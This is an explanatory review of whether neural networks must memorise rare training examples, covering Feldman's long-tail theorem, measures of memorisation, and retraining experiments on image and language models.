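# Do neural networks generalise first and memorise second? The long-tail theory of memorisation and its standing for language models

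## Three claims about memorisation and how each is measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, its weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, the training set. The network generalises if it also does well on examples outside the training set, which researchers check with a separate collection, the test set. It memorises an example if its good performance on that example depends on the example having been in the training set. Textbooks long treated memorisation as a symptom of overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data and does worse on new data. *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing* (Dankers, 2025) describes a shift away from that view, because large networks memorised a good deal and still generalised well.

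At each training step, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes the network's error on them, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Image classifiers commonly train for many epochs, while a large language model may pass over its data only once. Developers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any step, and researchers can later test what the network could do at that step.

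The weights form layers. The first layer takes the input, each later layer transforms the output of the one before it, and the last layer gives the answer. Researchers call layers near the input "early" and layers near the output "late" or "deep", so "early" can mean either a time in training or a position in the network.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers first train it on billions of tokens of general text, which is called pretraining. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset for one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

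### The random-label experiment

The present debate goes back to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. This left no pattern to find, but a small version of Inception, a standard image network, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, as it did with the true labels. On the test set it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, although the team had not adjusted the training settings for the new task. Training on random labels took only modestly longer than training on true ones.

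The random labels rule out one standard explanation of generalisation, that the network is too simple to fit arbitrary data and so whatever it does fit must be a real pattern. A second explanation, that regularisation (any technique that discourages complicated solutions) keeps the network simple in practice, also looks weak. The 85.75% came from a network without the usual regularisers, and switching them on raised the figure only to 89.05%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as an open puzzle that the same algorithm can fit nearly anything and yet generalises well on real data. The blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* points out that classical theory's bounds on test error remain valid but are too loose to explain the result.

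In a variant of the experiment that mattered more for later work, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the whole training set at every noise level, and test error rose steadily as the noise increased. At intermediate levels, the same network had learned the remaining pattern and stored the exceptions. This raises the questions of whether it needed to store them, when in training it did so, and in which layers.

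### Need, time and place

The *necessity claim* is that a learner must memorise some rare examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. Feldman (2019) proved a version of it in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* for long-tailed data, in which many rare subpopulations (groups of similar examples within a class) together make up a sizeable share of the whole. *Order in training* is the claim that a network learns general patterns in early steps and memorises in later ones. *Order in depth* is the claim that layers near the input hold general features and layers near the output hold memorised examples.

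None of the three claims implies another. Feldman's theory compares finished models and does not involve training steps or layers. Feldman expects his argument to cover nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store the whole training set and give each new item the label of the closest stored example. Such a classifier memorises by construction, but the two order claims do not apply to it because it has no layers and no gradual training. Both order claims could also hold where memorisation is useless or harmful. Given a dataset with thousands of examples of everything and a few labels flipped by accident, a network might learn the classes first and fit the flipped labels last, in its final layer.

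The order in training also does not determine the order across layers. A training step normally changes weights in every layer, so a network could store an exception in the first layer late in training. Neither order always holds. In grokking, a model fits its training data first and generalises only much later. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints and training data. Much of the memorisation they tracked took place before or while the models acquired basic grammar, and the lower layers were the most involved. These findings are roughly the reverse of both order claims, but they neither support nor weaken the necessity claim.

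The slogan "generalisation first, memorisation second" comes from *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (Dankers and Titov, 2024), which used it for a view from image classification research that networks generalise in earlier layers and memorise in later ones. Dankers and Titov's own tests on fine-tuned language models supported this view only in part. The slogan is easily read as a claim about training time, and one of the image studies they discuss reported that memorisation of mislabelled pictures appeared in both late layers and late epochs.

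There is also a decent argument for treating the claims as one. If a thousand negative reviews contain the word "dull", they all push the weights the same way, while a single odd review pushes its own way once per epoch. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives this as one reason why networks tend to learn shared structure faster than idiosyncratic detail, since shared structure receives more frequent and more consistent updates. Rare examples share few features with others, so one would expect a network to learn them late. A similar argument applies to depth. Every example passes through the early layers, so these should favour features that many examples can use, and the network can handle exceptions in the last layers, once those features are available. Both arguments rely on assumptions about the training algorithm that the necessity claim does not need. The first is also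 weaker for an odd passage that occurs in hundreds of copies, because its updates are frequent and consistent too.

### Measuring memorisation

Feldman defined *label memorisation* for a training algorithm A, a training set S and its i-th example, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without example i]

Here h is the trained model, and the probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. A value near 1 means that the model almost always predicts the example's label when the example is in the training set and almost never does otherwise. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when the value exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5. The average value over the training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. The accuracy figures from the random-label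 experiments therefore imply that average label memorisation was about 0.14 for the unregularised Inception network on true labels and about 0.90 on random ones.

A film review might begin "A triumph. I have not slept so well in years." Its correct label is negative. Classifiers trained without this review might rely mostly on the word "triumph" and answer "negative" only 10% of the time, while classifiers trained with it answer "negative" 95% of the time. The difference, 0.85, is the review's label memorisation. If an annotator missed the joke and marked the review positive, classifiers trained without it would still answer "positive" 90% of the time. Training on it might raise this to 98%, so label memorisation would be only 0.08 even though the label is wrong.

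Taken literally, the definition requires retraining for every example removed, though Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, describe estimates that need less computation because they leave out many examples at once. A high score also doesn't show whether the memorised label helps on new data, because a garbage example and the only example of a rare but real group can get the same score.

*Noisy examples* are a substitute that needs only one training run. Researchers change the labels of a share of the training set (15% in Dankers and Titov's case), train the model, and count how many of the changed labels it predicts. A model that had never trained on such an example would usually predict the original label, so the second term of Feldman's formula is close to zero and the first term is enough. Researchers can also track *true-label accuracy*, which is how often the model predicts a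 noisy example's original label despite being trained on the changed one. Both measures are easy to repeat at every checkpoint or after a change to a single layer, which is why much of the evidence on when and where memorisation happens relies on noisy examples.

The substitution changes what is measured. If a researcher flips the sarcastic review's label from negative to positive and the model answers "positive", the review counts as memorised, although its label memorisation is 0.08. More seriously, a random flip will often land in a well-populated group whose other members contradict the new label. The necessity claim is mainly about singletons, which are alone in their subpopulation and have no such neighbours. Feldman notes that memorising a mislabelled example among many similar ones is unnecessary and can be harmful. A network might well fit contradicted labels late and still store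 rare, correct examples early. Dankers and Titov acknowledge that flipped labels may not behave like naturally odd cases such as sarcasm.

Pretraining text has no labels, so *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) replaces the probability of a label with a performance score. It defines *counterfactual memorisation* as a model's average performance on a text when the training set included it, minus the average when it did not. Performance is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, given the true preceding text. For each of three datasets, the researchers trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of the documents. For every document, they then compared the hundred or so models that had trained on it with the rest. Text with many near-copies scores low, because removing one copy leaves the others in the training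 set. If forty websites had reposted the sarcastic review, for example, its score would be close to zero. Among documents with near-duplicates, the correlation between the number of copies and the score was −0.39. The very hardest text also scores low, because even the models that trained on it predict it badly.

The same forty copies would make the review a good candidate for *verbatim memorisation*. In the test that Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) applied to Pythia in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, the model receives the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and continues with the most probable token at each step. The sequence counts as memorised if the next 32 tokens match exactly. This needs only one trained model, but the result depends on the prompt. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language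 Models*, found that models reproduce more training text when given longer prompts. The test is also brittle, because a single wrong token in the 32 counts as a failure. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences they sampled from Biderman's published lists, and they suspect small numerical differences between computers and implementations.

An exact match also doesn't prove that the model recalled anything. A model can count from 1 to 1,000 without having stored that string, and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ as a similar example. The paper instead measures *unintended memorisation*, the information, in bits, that a model holds about its particular training set beyond what it has learned about the data in general. For a single text, this is the length of its shortest description given a reference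 model, which stands in for general knowledge, minus the length of its shortest description given both the reference model and the model under study. A text with probability p under a model takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. If the reference model gives the sarcastic review a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the model under study gives it 2⁻¹²⁰, the result is 80 bits, a substantial partial memory that the 32-token test could easily miss.

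The result then depends on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on a much bigger collection that included the smaller model's training data. This larger model may itself have memorised the review, in which case the method counts the smaller model's memory of it as general knowledge. The term "unintended memorisation" can also mislead, because earlier papers used it for the storage of secrets irrelevant to the task, such as social security numbers. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) survey those papers in *Memorization in deep learning*.

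The choice of measure can reverse the order in which strings appear to be memorised. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained the language model Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial language and tracked three strings of different frequency. When they counted a string as memorised once the model's error on it fell below a fixed threshold, the most frequent string came first, at epoch 6, and the others followed at epochs 10 and 12. When they compared the model with one trained without the string, as counterfactual memorisation requires, the rarest string came first and the most frequent last. The measures also gave different starting points for memorisation in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali text.

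## The proof that rare examples must be memorised

Feldman's argument that memorisation is necessary concerns label memorisation and starts from a deliberately simple model of classification. There are N subpopulations, and in the simplest version each is a single point that resembles no other. Every point has a label and a frequency, the chance that a random example will be that point. A learning algorithm receives n random labelled examples and must then label new ones.

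Feldman generates a problem by independently picking a frequency for each point from a fixed list (the prior), then rescaling the frequencies so that they sum to 1. A separate random draw sets the labels. The algorithm may use the prior but is not told how common any particular point is. For a large share of the points, the algorithm must also be unable to predict the label well before seeing the point, either because the labels follow no pattern or because finding the pattern would take an infeasible amount of computation. The algorithm's score is its average error over all the problems this procedure can generate, because an algorithm built for one known problem could contain the answers.

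### The theorem and why it holds

An algorithm fits a training example if the finished classifier gives that example its training label. The theorem covers examples of every multiplicity, but singletons are the important case. For them it states that

average error ≥ lowest achievable average error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons not fitted

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E is the average over the frequencies that the prior produces. τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in n examples. The baseline is the best that any algorithm could do with the same n examples. This may still be poor, because every algorithm can only guess on subpopulations missing from the training set.

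The formula for τ₁ follows from Bayes' rule. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. If we average α weighted by these probabilities, the factor n cancels, which gives the ratio above.

Because the frequencies and labels were drawn separately, they remain independent once the training set is known. The expected error is therefore the sum, over all subpopulations, of the chance that the classifier is wrong about the subpopulation multiplied by the subpopulation's expected frequency. For a singleton, the expected frequency is τ₁. An algorithm can reduce the singleton's term to zero by predicting the label it saw, and each singleton it fails to fit adds τ₁ to the error. For subpopulations that never appeared, no algorithm can do better than predicting the most probable label. Whatever the prior, the optimal strategy is thus to store the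 whole training set and predict the most probable label for each unseen subpopulation.

This is a result about fitting, and one more step connects it to memorisation. It follows from the definition of label memorisation that

chance of misfitting an example = chance of getting it wrong without training on it − its label memorisation.

Suppose that without a singleton in its training data, an algorithm can only guess the singleton's label from ten equally likely classes. It then guesses wrong 90% of the time, so to fit the singleton reliably it needs a label memorisation of 0.9. If the algorithm can already predict the label from the rest of the data, it can fit the example without memorising it. When the training data contains two examples of the same subpopulation, the algorithm can predict the label of each from the other, so the argument is mainly about singletons.

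Nothing in the proof concerns training steps or layers, so it has no bearing on order in training or order in depth.

### Useful and worthless singletons

The theorem has force because a singleton from a useful rare group looks the same as a worthless outlier. Suppose that 10% of subpopulations have frequency 1/n and the other 90% have frequency 1/(100n). A subpopulation of the common type appears exactly once with probability of about 0.37, and one of the very rare type with probability of about 0.0099. Taking account of how many there are of each, the chance that a given singleton is of the common type is

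(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.0099) ≈ 0.8.

The expected frequency τ₁ is then about 0.8 × 1/n + 0.2 × 1/(100n), or 0.81/n.

With n = 10,000, there would be about 9,200 subpopulations of the common type and 82,600 of the very rare type. The training set would contain roughly 3,400 singletons from the common type and 800 from the very rare type. With two classes, an algorithm that stores no singletons and guesses instead loses about 17 percentage points of accuracy. Discarding only the 800 very rare singletons would lose about 0.04 points, but the algorithm can't tell them apart from the others, so it has to store them all.

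The value of τ₁ depends heavily on how much of the data has a frequency near 1/n. If only 1% of the subpopulations had frequency 1/n, τ₁ would fall to about 0.28/n, and if none did it would be 0.01/n. Feldman proves more generally that when no frequencies are of the order of 1/n, ignoring every singleton adds almost nothing to the error, even if singletons make up much of the training set. For memorisation to matter, the long tail must therefore contain many groups that are just common enough to appear about once.

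Feldman's main numerical case uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. With N = n = 50,000, each unfitted singleton adds about 0.47/n to the expected error, five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. About 17% of the training examples are singletons. An algorithm that does no better than chance on them in a ten-class problem loses about 7 points of accuracy, in addition to an unavoidable error of about 15%. With two classes, the loss is about 4 points on top of 8.5%, because guessing is right more often.

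An algorithm tuned to the usual learning-theory bounds on test error would do the opposite and fit no singletons. These bounds don't use a prior over frequencies, so they must hold even when every singleton is an outlier, in which case storing singletons gains nothing. In Feldman's example, half of the probability is in groups of frequency 1/n and half in groups of frequency 1/n². An algorithm that fits only half of the training set has a test error more than 13 points above the optimum, whereas one with access to the true frequencies could skip the rarest groups while adding at most 1/n to its error.

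The argument is most open to challenge in its assumption that nothing about an example hints at its frequency. Real data often contains such hints, since corrupted photographs tend to look corrupted and spam tends to look like spam. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that existing theory and experiments fail to separate valid but unusual examples from errors. They distinguish rare classes, atypical examples within a class, and noise, and describe proposed tests for telling the last two apart, such as whether separately trained models agree on an example. If such tests work, an algorithm could use them to skip some of the worthless singletons with little loss of accuracy. The necessity claim would then cover only the examples that still look as if they might be useful.

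### Wrong labels, continuous data and limits on memory

Feldman extends the theorem to training sets with mislabelled examples. A singleton's observed label is still the best guess if, given the rest of the data, it is more probable than any other label. Not fitting it then increases the expected error by τ₁ times the gap between its probability and that of the next most probable label. If data collection replaces 20% of labels with random ones and the rest of the data gives no information about the label, this gap is 0.8, so not fitting a singleton adds 80% as much error as it would with clean labels. The algorithm will store some wrong labels, but storing them is still the best policy for singletons, and only for singletons.

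In continuous data, a training example such as a photograph will almost never recur exactly, so a classifier's answer on it has no direct effect on test error. If we altered a classifier to mislabel its training photographs and left its other answers unchanged, its test accuracy would stay the same. Fitting a training example therefore affects test error only if the answer carries over to other members of its subpopulation. Feldman calls this *coupling*. For singletons, its strength is a number λ₁ between 0 and 1, and each unfitted singleton now raises the expected error by λ₁τ₁.

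A nearest-neighbour classifier has full coupling when the groups are well separated, because one stored example then determines the answer for its whole group. Feldman also proves strong coupling for a class of linear classifiers on high-dimensional data whose groups have little in common. There is no proof for deep networks. The evidence for coupling in them is the observation that a network's last hidden layer has some properties of both kinds of classifier, together with later retraining experiments on ImageNet and other image collections.

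The theorem also puts a price on limiting memorisation. Differential privacy is a guarantee that no single training example changes the distribution of an algorithm's output by more than a set amount, which caps label memorisation directly. Regularisation and model compression (shrinking a network to save memory) can cap it as well. Feldman calculates the cost for ten classes, Zipf frequencies and a cap of 0.5:

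| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Suppose a dataset of 60,000 examples combines the problems in the first two rows, with 50,000 examples from one group of people and 10,000 from another. The same cap reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group as for the larger one. Feldman cites experiments on both private training and compressed networks in which errors increased most for smaller groups and unusual examples.

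Privately trained image classifiers give some support to the prediction that overall accuracy drops. In one comparison that Feldman quotes, a private method reached 98% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The same models trained without privacy reached 99.2% and 92.8%. The gap is an upper limit on what memorisation contributes, because private training lowers accuracy for other reasons too. Feldman expects better techniques to close part of it.

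Arpit and colleagues (2017) found that some regularisers made it harder for networks to fit random labels while hardly affecting test accuracy on true labels, and they concluded that learning does not need memorisation. Feldman replies that almost all of these networks still fitted their true training labels nearly perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78%. By the definition of label memorisation, a gap that large means the networks had memorised many labels. Only two of the regularisers stopped the networks from fully fitting the training set, and those two reduced test accuracy as well as the ability to fit random labels. Feldman's reply seems right as far as it goes, since a network that cannot memorise everything can still memorise the examples that matter.

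### A version with clusters, and a test on film reviews

Feldman's theorem gives a lower bound on error but does not identify a practical algorithm that reaches the optimum on continuous data. In *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) built a small example, motivated by sentiment classification, to compare two specific classifiers. Suppose we score each sentence of a film review by its number of positive phrases minus its number of negative ones. Positive sentences cluster around a positive value and most negative sentences around a negative one. A minority of negative sentences contain a lot of praise before an insult and score even higher than the typical positive sentence.

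In the mathematical version, each cluster is a Gaussian, a round cloud of points. Positive examples centre on a point μ. A share p of the negative examples centre on −μ and the remaining 1 − p centre on 3μ, so the positive cluster lies between the two negative ones. A linear classifier has a single flat boundary, so it cannot separate the positive cluster from both negative clusters. Its error is at least about (1 − p)/2, or 5% when p = 0.9, however far apart the clusters are. A classifier that fits a separate Gaussian to the smaller negative cluster can get close to zero error.

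This illustrates well how ignoring a rare group harms a classifier, but it is weaker evidence about single examples. In the default simulations, with p = 0.9 and 7,000 training examples, around 350 examples would belong to the minority cluster. Removing any one of them would hardly change the classifier, so their label memorisation would be low. Memorisation in Feldman's sense appears only when the minority shrinks to about one example. Bolatov and colleagues describe the better classifier as properly fitted, with as many components as the data require.

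They also ran a test on real text, using 6,920 training sentences from film reviews and DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model with six layers. One version trained only a linear classifier on top of the fixed pretrained layers, while the other fine-tuned all 66 million parameters. The team estimated a memorisation score for each training sentence, removed the highest-scoring sentences in increasing proportions, and retrained both versions. The linear version always made more errors, but the gap narrowed slightly as the team removed more sentences, and it was no longer statistically significant at high levels of removal.

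The direction of the result agrees with the theory, but the test is weak evidence. Full fine-tuning changes the network's representation of every sentence, including common ones, so the two versions differ in much more than their capacity to store exceptions. The scores were approximations, and when the procedure removed many examples, it also discarded ordinary sentences, which made both versions perform worse. Bolatov and colleagues call the test indirect because nobody can check whether real reviews follow their model.

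### From labels to whole examples

Feldman's theorem doesn't explain why language models store names, addresses and long passages, which take far more than the one bit needed for the label of a film review. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed problems in which an accurate model must store almost all the information in some of its training examples, including details that are useless for the task.

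One of these problems is a simplified form of next-token prediction. Each subpopulation has an identifying number and a random reference string of d bits. A training example consists of the identifier and the opening of the string, cut off at a random length, and its label is the next bit. Noise flips each bit, including the label, with a small fixed probability. At test time, the model receives an identifier and another noisy opening, usually of a different length, and must predict the next bit.

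When a subpopulation has only one training example, the algorithm has to keep every bit of it, because the test question may concern any position in the string and the algorithm cannot tell which bits the noise has flipped. Brown and colleagues prove that, with as many equally common subpopulations as training examples, a model whose error approaches the optimum must contain nearly all the information in these singletons, which make up about 37% of the training set. If noise flips 5% of the bits in a 500-bit opening, it adds about 143 bits of information, and a near-optimal model stores almost all of that too.

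The proof concerns how much information a model carries about its training set for an observer who already knows the full data distribution. This is similar to unintended memorisation, with the true distribution replacing the reference model. Unlike Feldman's theorem, the result rules out learning a compact model from the sample even when one exists. In a related problem about labelling clusters, an algorithm that knew the distribution could write down a classifier in exponentially fewer bits than an algorithm that has to learn from the sample.

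Brown and colleagues also trained logistic regression models and neural networks on artificial data from the clustering problem, then tried to reconstruct the singletons by querying the models. They recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average. This shows that an attacker can sometimes extract the stored information, which the theorem does not guarantee.

The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, so that nothing learned about one helps with another. Brown and colleagues accept that this greatly simplifies real language, where a rare legal phrase shares its grammar and most of its words with other text. They expect weaker results to survive without the assumption, provided that examples mix useful and irrelevant information that the algorithm cannot separate. The requirement to memorise also weakens if the training set grows while the data distribution stays fixed, because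 singletons eventually disappear.

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out how quickly the need to memorise weakens as the number of examples grows. In their basic task, a classifier must distinguish members of one cluster from background data in d dimensions, given k examples of the cluster. They set the difficulty so that a single example is enough for high accuracy. An accurate classifier must contain some information about a fresh test example, and all of that information must come through the training examples. Because each training example is only weakly related to the test example, the classifier has to retain a lot of information about the training data to have even a little about the test example.

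For Gaussian clusters in d dimensions with k examples each, the minimum memorisation required is of the order of d/k bits, and simple algorithms nearly achieve this until k reaches about √d. With 10,000 dimensions, going from one example to ten would cut the minimum from roughly 10,000 bits to roughly 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In a binary version of the task, almost no memorisation is needed once k is well above √d. For the clusters that Brown and colleagues used, each extra example cuts the minimum by a factor of four. In a dataset with many clusters, those with the fewest examples contribute most to the total.

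The theorem assumes independent examples. Forty independent reviews that make the same kind of joke would reduce the need to store any one of them, but forty reposts of a single review would not, because they contain no more information than one copy. The theory therefore does not explain why a model would need to reproduce a passage just because it occurs many times in the training data.

### Combining rare items

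In Feldman's formula, the value of a stored example depends only on the frequency of its own subpopulation. This may understate its value if a model can combine several stored items. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a linear model in which each example contains a few of many possible features, and feature frequencies follow a long tail. The model learns a weight for each feature and adds up the weights of those present. Training finds the solution with the smallest overall weights among those that fit the training data best.

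Zhou and colleagues prove that this solution recovers the weights of the common features and of many features that occurred only once. It can then predict well on test examples that combine several of these rare features, even if no training example contained them together. When the training labels are noisy, the error on such combinations can grow with the number of rare features, because the model learned each rare feature's weight from one noisy observation.

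The theorem concerns a linear model, which combines features automatically, so it does not show that a neural network would do the same. The team therefore trained image networks to add up three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest digit in the training data. Networks that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well on unseen combinations that included a 9, while a network that took in all three images at once did much worse. In another experiment, the team inserted characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, so that each character class appeared exactly once in training. Networks that processed each image separately could handle test examples with two such characters, but only if they had memorised the training data. Strong weight decay, a regulariser that shrinks the weights, prevented memorisation and hurt performance.

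This strengthens the case for storing rare examples, but only if the architecture can reuse them. Language seems a natural place for such reuse, since two rare names might each appear once in training and later appear together in a question. However, the experiments used only small images, and the network with the better results had the division into three digits built into its design.

### One label, many continuations

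Applying this to language models requires defining subpopulations and their labels. Feldman and colleagues treat a language model as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, because it assigns probabilities to the next token. In their view, the model represents contexts as points in a space where contexts with similar meanings lie close together. Natural text then forms a long-tailed mixture of clusters, and contexts in the same cluster "typically have the same label".

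That last assumption fits some text well. The words "the capital of Burkina Faso is" have one correct continuation, however the sentence begins, and so does the opening of a phone number or a line from a poem. But the assumption fits most prose badly. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats the next token as a random draw from a distribution over possible continuations. In its example, friends in a story meet in a bar and order a drink, which could be a "beer", "cocktail" or "glass of wine".

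As an invented example, suppose that the true chances in contexts like this one are 40% for "beer", 30% for "cocktail" and 30% for "glass", and that the training set contains a single such context, which continues with "cocktail". A model that has learned about bars from other text could answer "beer" and be right 40% of the time, while a model that stores the continuation it saw would answer "cocktail" and be right 30% of the time. Storing the continuation does more harm under the usual training objective, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token. If the model that stored it puts 98% on "cocktail" and 1% on each alternative, its average loss is about 4.7 bits per token, compared with 1.6 bits for a model that gives the true probabilities.

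Feldman's extension to mislabelled data excludes this case. In it, not fitting a singleton raises the expected error only if the observed label is the most probable one given everything else, and "cocktail" is not. Storing the continuation would still help a model that had no idea what people order in bars. Averaged over which of the three continuations the training set contained, the stored answer would be right 34% of the time, far better than a random guess from a vocabulary of 30,000 to 100,000 tokens. The value of storing a rare continuation therefore depends on how well the model can predict it from general knowledge, and a capable language model can often do so quite well. A later section on controlled experiments with small language models includes a case where replaying rare contexts did damage.

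The next-symbol problem of Brown and colleagues has the same difficulty. Each of its subpopulations has one reference string, and the noise flips only a minority of the bits, so every position has a single right answer even though some examples contain the wrong bit. In real text, by contrast, no continuation occurs more than half the time in some contexts.

Coupling is a second weak point in applying the proof to language. A model that can recite a rare paragraph has fitted it, but fitting it improves test performance only if the stored information affects predictions on other texts of the same kind. If the model can complete the paragraph from its exact opening but cannot use its facts to answer a differently worded question, λ₁ is close to zero and so is the benefit. Verbatim memorisation may often work this way, and neither Feldman's theorem nor its successors establish how strong the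 coupling is in a language model.

A proof that memorisation is necessary for open-ended text would probably have to concern probabilities. After seeing "cocktail" once in a context, a good model should raise that word's probability a little and leave plenty for "beer". Such a model holds some information about that training text, perhaps a fraction of a bit per token, but can't reproduce it. None of the theoretical work above proves that a model needs a minimum amount of this partial memory when a context has many valid continuations.

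The closest result for language comes from experiments with artificial languages, from which Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a model cannot learn a language optimally without memorising some of its training strings. They count a string as memorised only if the model does better on it than knowledge of the language would allow. Their conclusion applies to the models and training methods they tried, whereas Feldman's bound covers every possible algorithm. They also found that training less often on the strings most at risk of memorisation reduced memorisation and made learning more stable, so at least some of the memorisation was unnecessary. Their analysis focused on how often each string occurs and left aside other sources of difficulty, such as complex syntax, and they say their results still need validation on a wider range of natural text.

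## Retraining with examples left out: images, then text

Feldman's theorem assumes that the frequencies of the subpopulations come from a known list, which nobody has for real photographs or text. But the long-tail theory makes two predictions that researchers can test without one. A network trained on real data should memorise many labels, and some of the memorised examples should each raise accuracy on a few similar test examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested both predictions by retraining image networks thousands of times on different parts of MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes.

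### Scores from random subsets

Label memorisation is defined by comparing models trained with and without each example, but training is random, so a single pair of runs gives mostly noise. Estimating one example's score with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, so n examples take on the order of n/σ². For CIFAR-100, a standard deviation of 0.1 would require about five million runs.

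Feldman and Zhang instead drew random subsets containing 70% of the training set and trained a new network on each. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100. The estimated memorisation of example i is

share of networks trained with i that give i its label − share of networks trained without i that give i its label.

For an ImageNet picture, this compares about 1,400 networks with about 600. Every network contributes to the score of every picture, so the number of runs no longer depends on the size of the dataset. If t is the number of networks and p is the smaller of the two shares (here 0.3), the expected squared error is at most

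1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2.

This guarantees a typical error of at most about 0.05 with 2,000 networks and 0.035 with 4,000. The actual error is usually smaller, because the networks give the same answer for most pictures.

The same networks also provide a second measure, *influence*. The influence of a training example on a test example is the share of networks trained with the training example that get the test example right, minus the share of networks trained without it that do. Memorisation is the influence of a training example on itself.

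The method measures memorisation in a training set 30% smaller than the real one, so it will usually overstate how much a network memorises when it trains on everything. Suppose a photograph has one near-copy in the training set, and a network labels the photograph correctly if it trained on either copy and incorrectly if it trained on neither. Removing the photograph from the full training set changes nothing, so its label memorisation is zero. Among random 70% subsets that lack the photograph, about 30% also lack the near-copy, so the estimated score is about 0.3. It would be about 0.5 with subsets of half the data and 0.75 with subsets of a quarter. Larger subsets would reduce this problem but leave fewer networks that had not trained on a given example, so 70% was a compromise.

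### Removing the memorised images

For ImageNet and CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang used ResNet50, an image network from 2015. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 images (36%) scored above 0.25. Few MNIST images scored this high, which fits the theory, because MNIST's digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. Images with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, while those near 0 looked typical.

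When Feldman and Zhang removed the memorised 32% of ImageNet and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorised images contributed more to accuracy than random ones, but only by about 0.8 points for almost a third of the dataset.

This gap is hard to interpret. The memorised set includes mislabelled pictures, whose removal should do no harm, so the useful pictures in it must matter more to accuracy than the set's total effect suggests. A random 32% of the images also contains about a third of the memorised ones, which makes the two sets less different. The rest of the random set is mostly easy images that can be removed with little effect. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) identified 3,809 CIFAR-100 training images that a network never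 got wrong again once it had learned them. Removing them, about 8% of the training set, left test accuracy unchanged.

The removal test also differs from the comparison in the theorem. The theorem compares algorithms that fit the singletons with algorithms that do not, given the same data. In the removal test, the network loses the image as well as the memorised label. A network might learn something about bobsleds in general from an odd photograph of one, even if it never fitted the photograph's label. The 3.4 points therefore measure the value of the images as training data, which may be greater than the value of memorising their labels. The same caution applies to *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024), which similarly reports that, for image networks trained without labels, removing the most memorised images harmed performance on later tasks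 more than removing random ones.

### Training images that help on one test image

The more specific prediction is about individual pairs of training and test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Of these, affected by only one training image |
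|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

The last column matters most for the theory, which is mainly about singletons. Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image.

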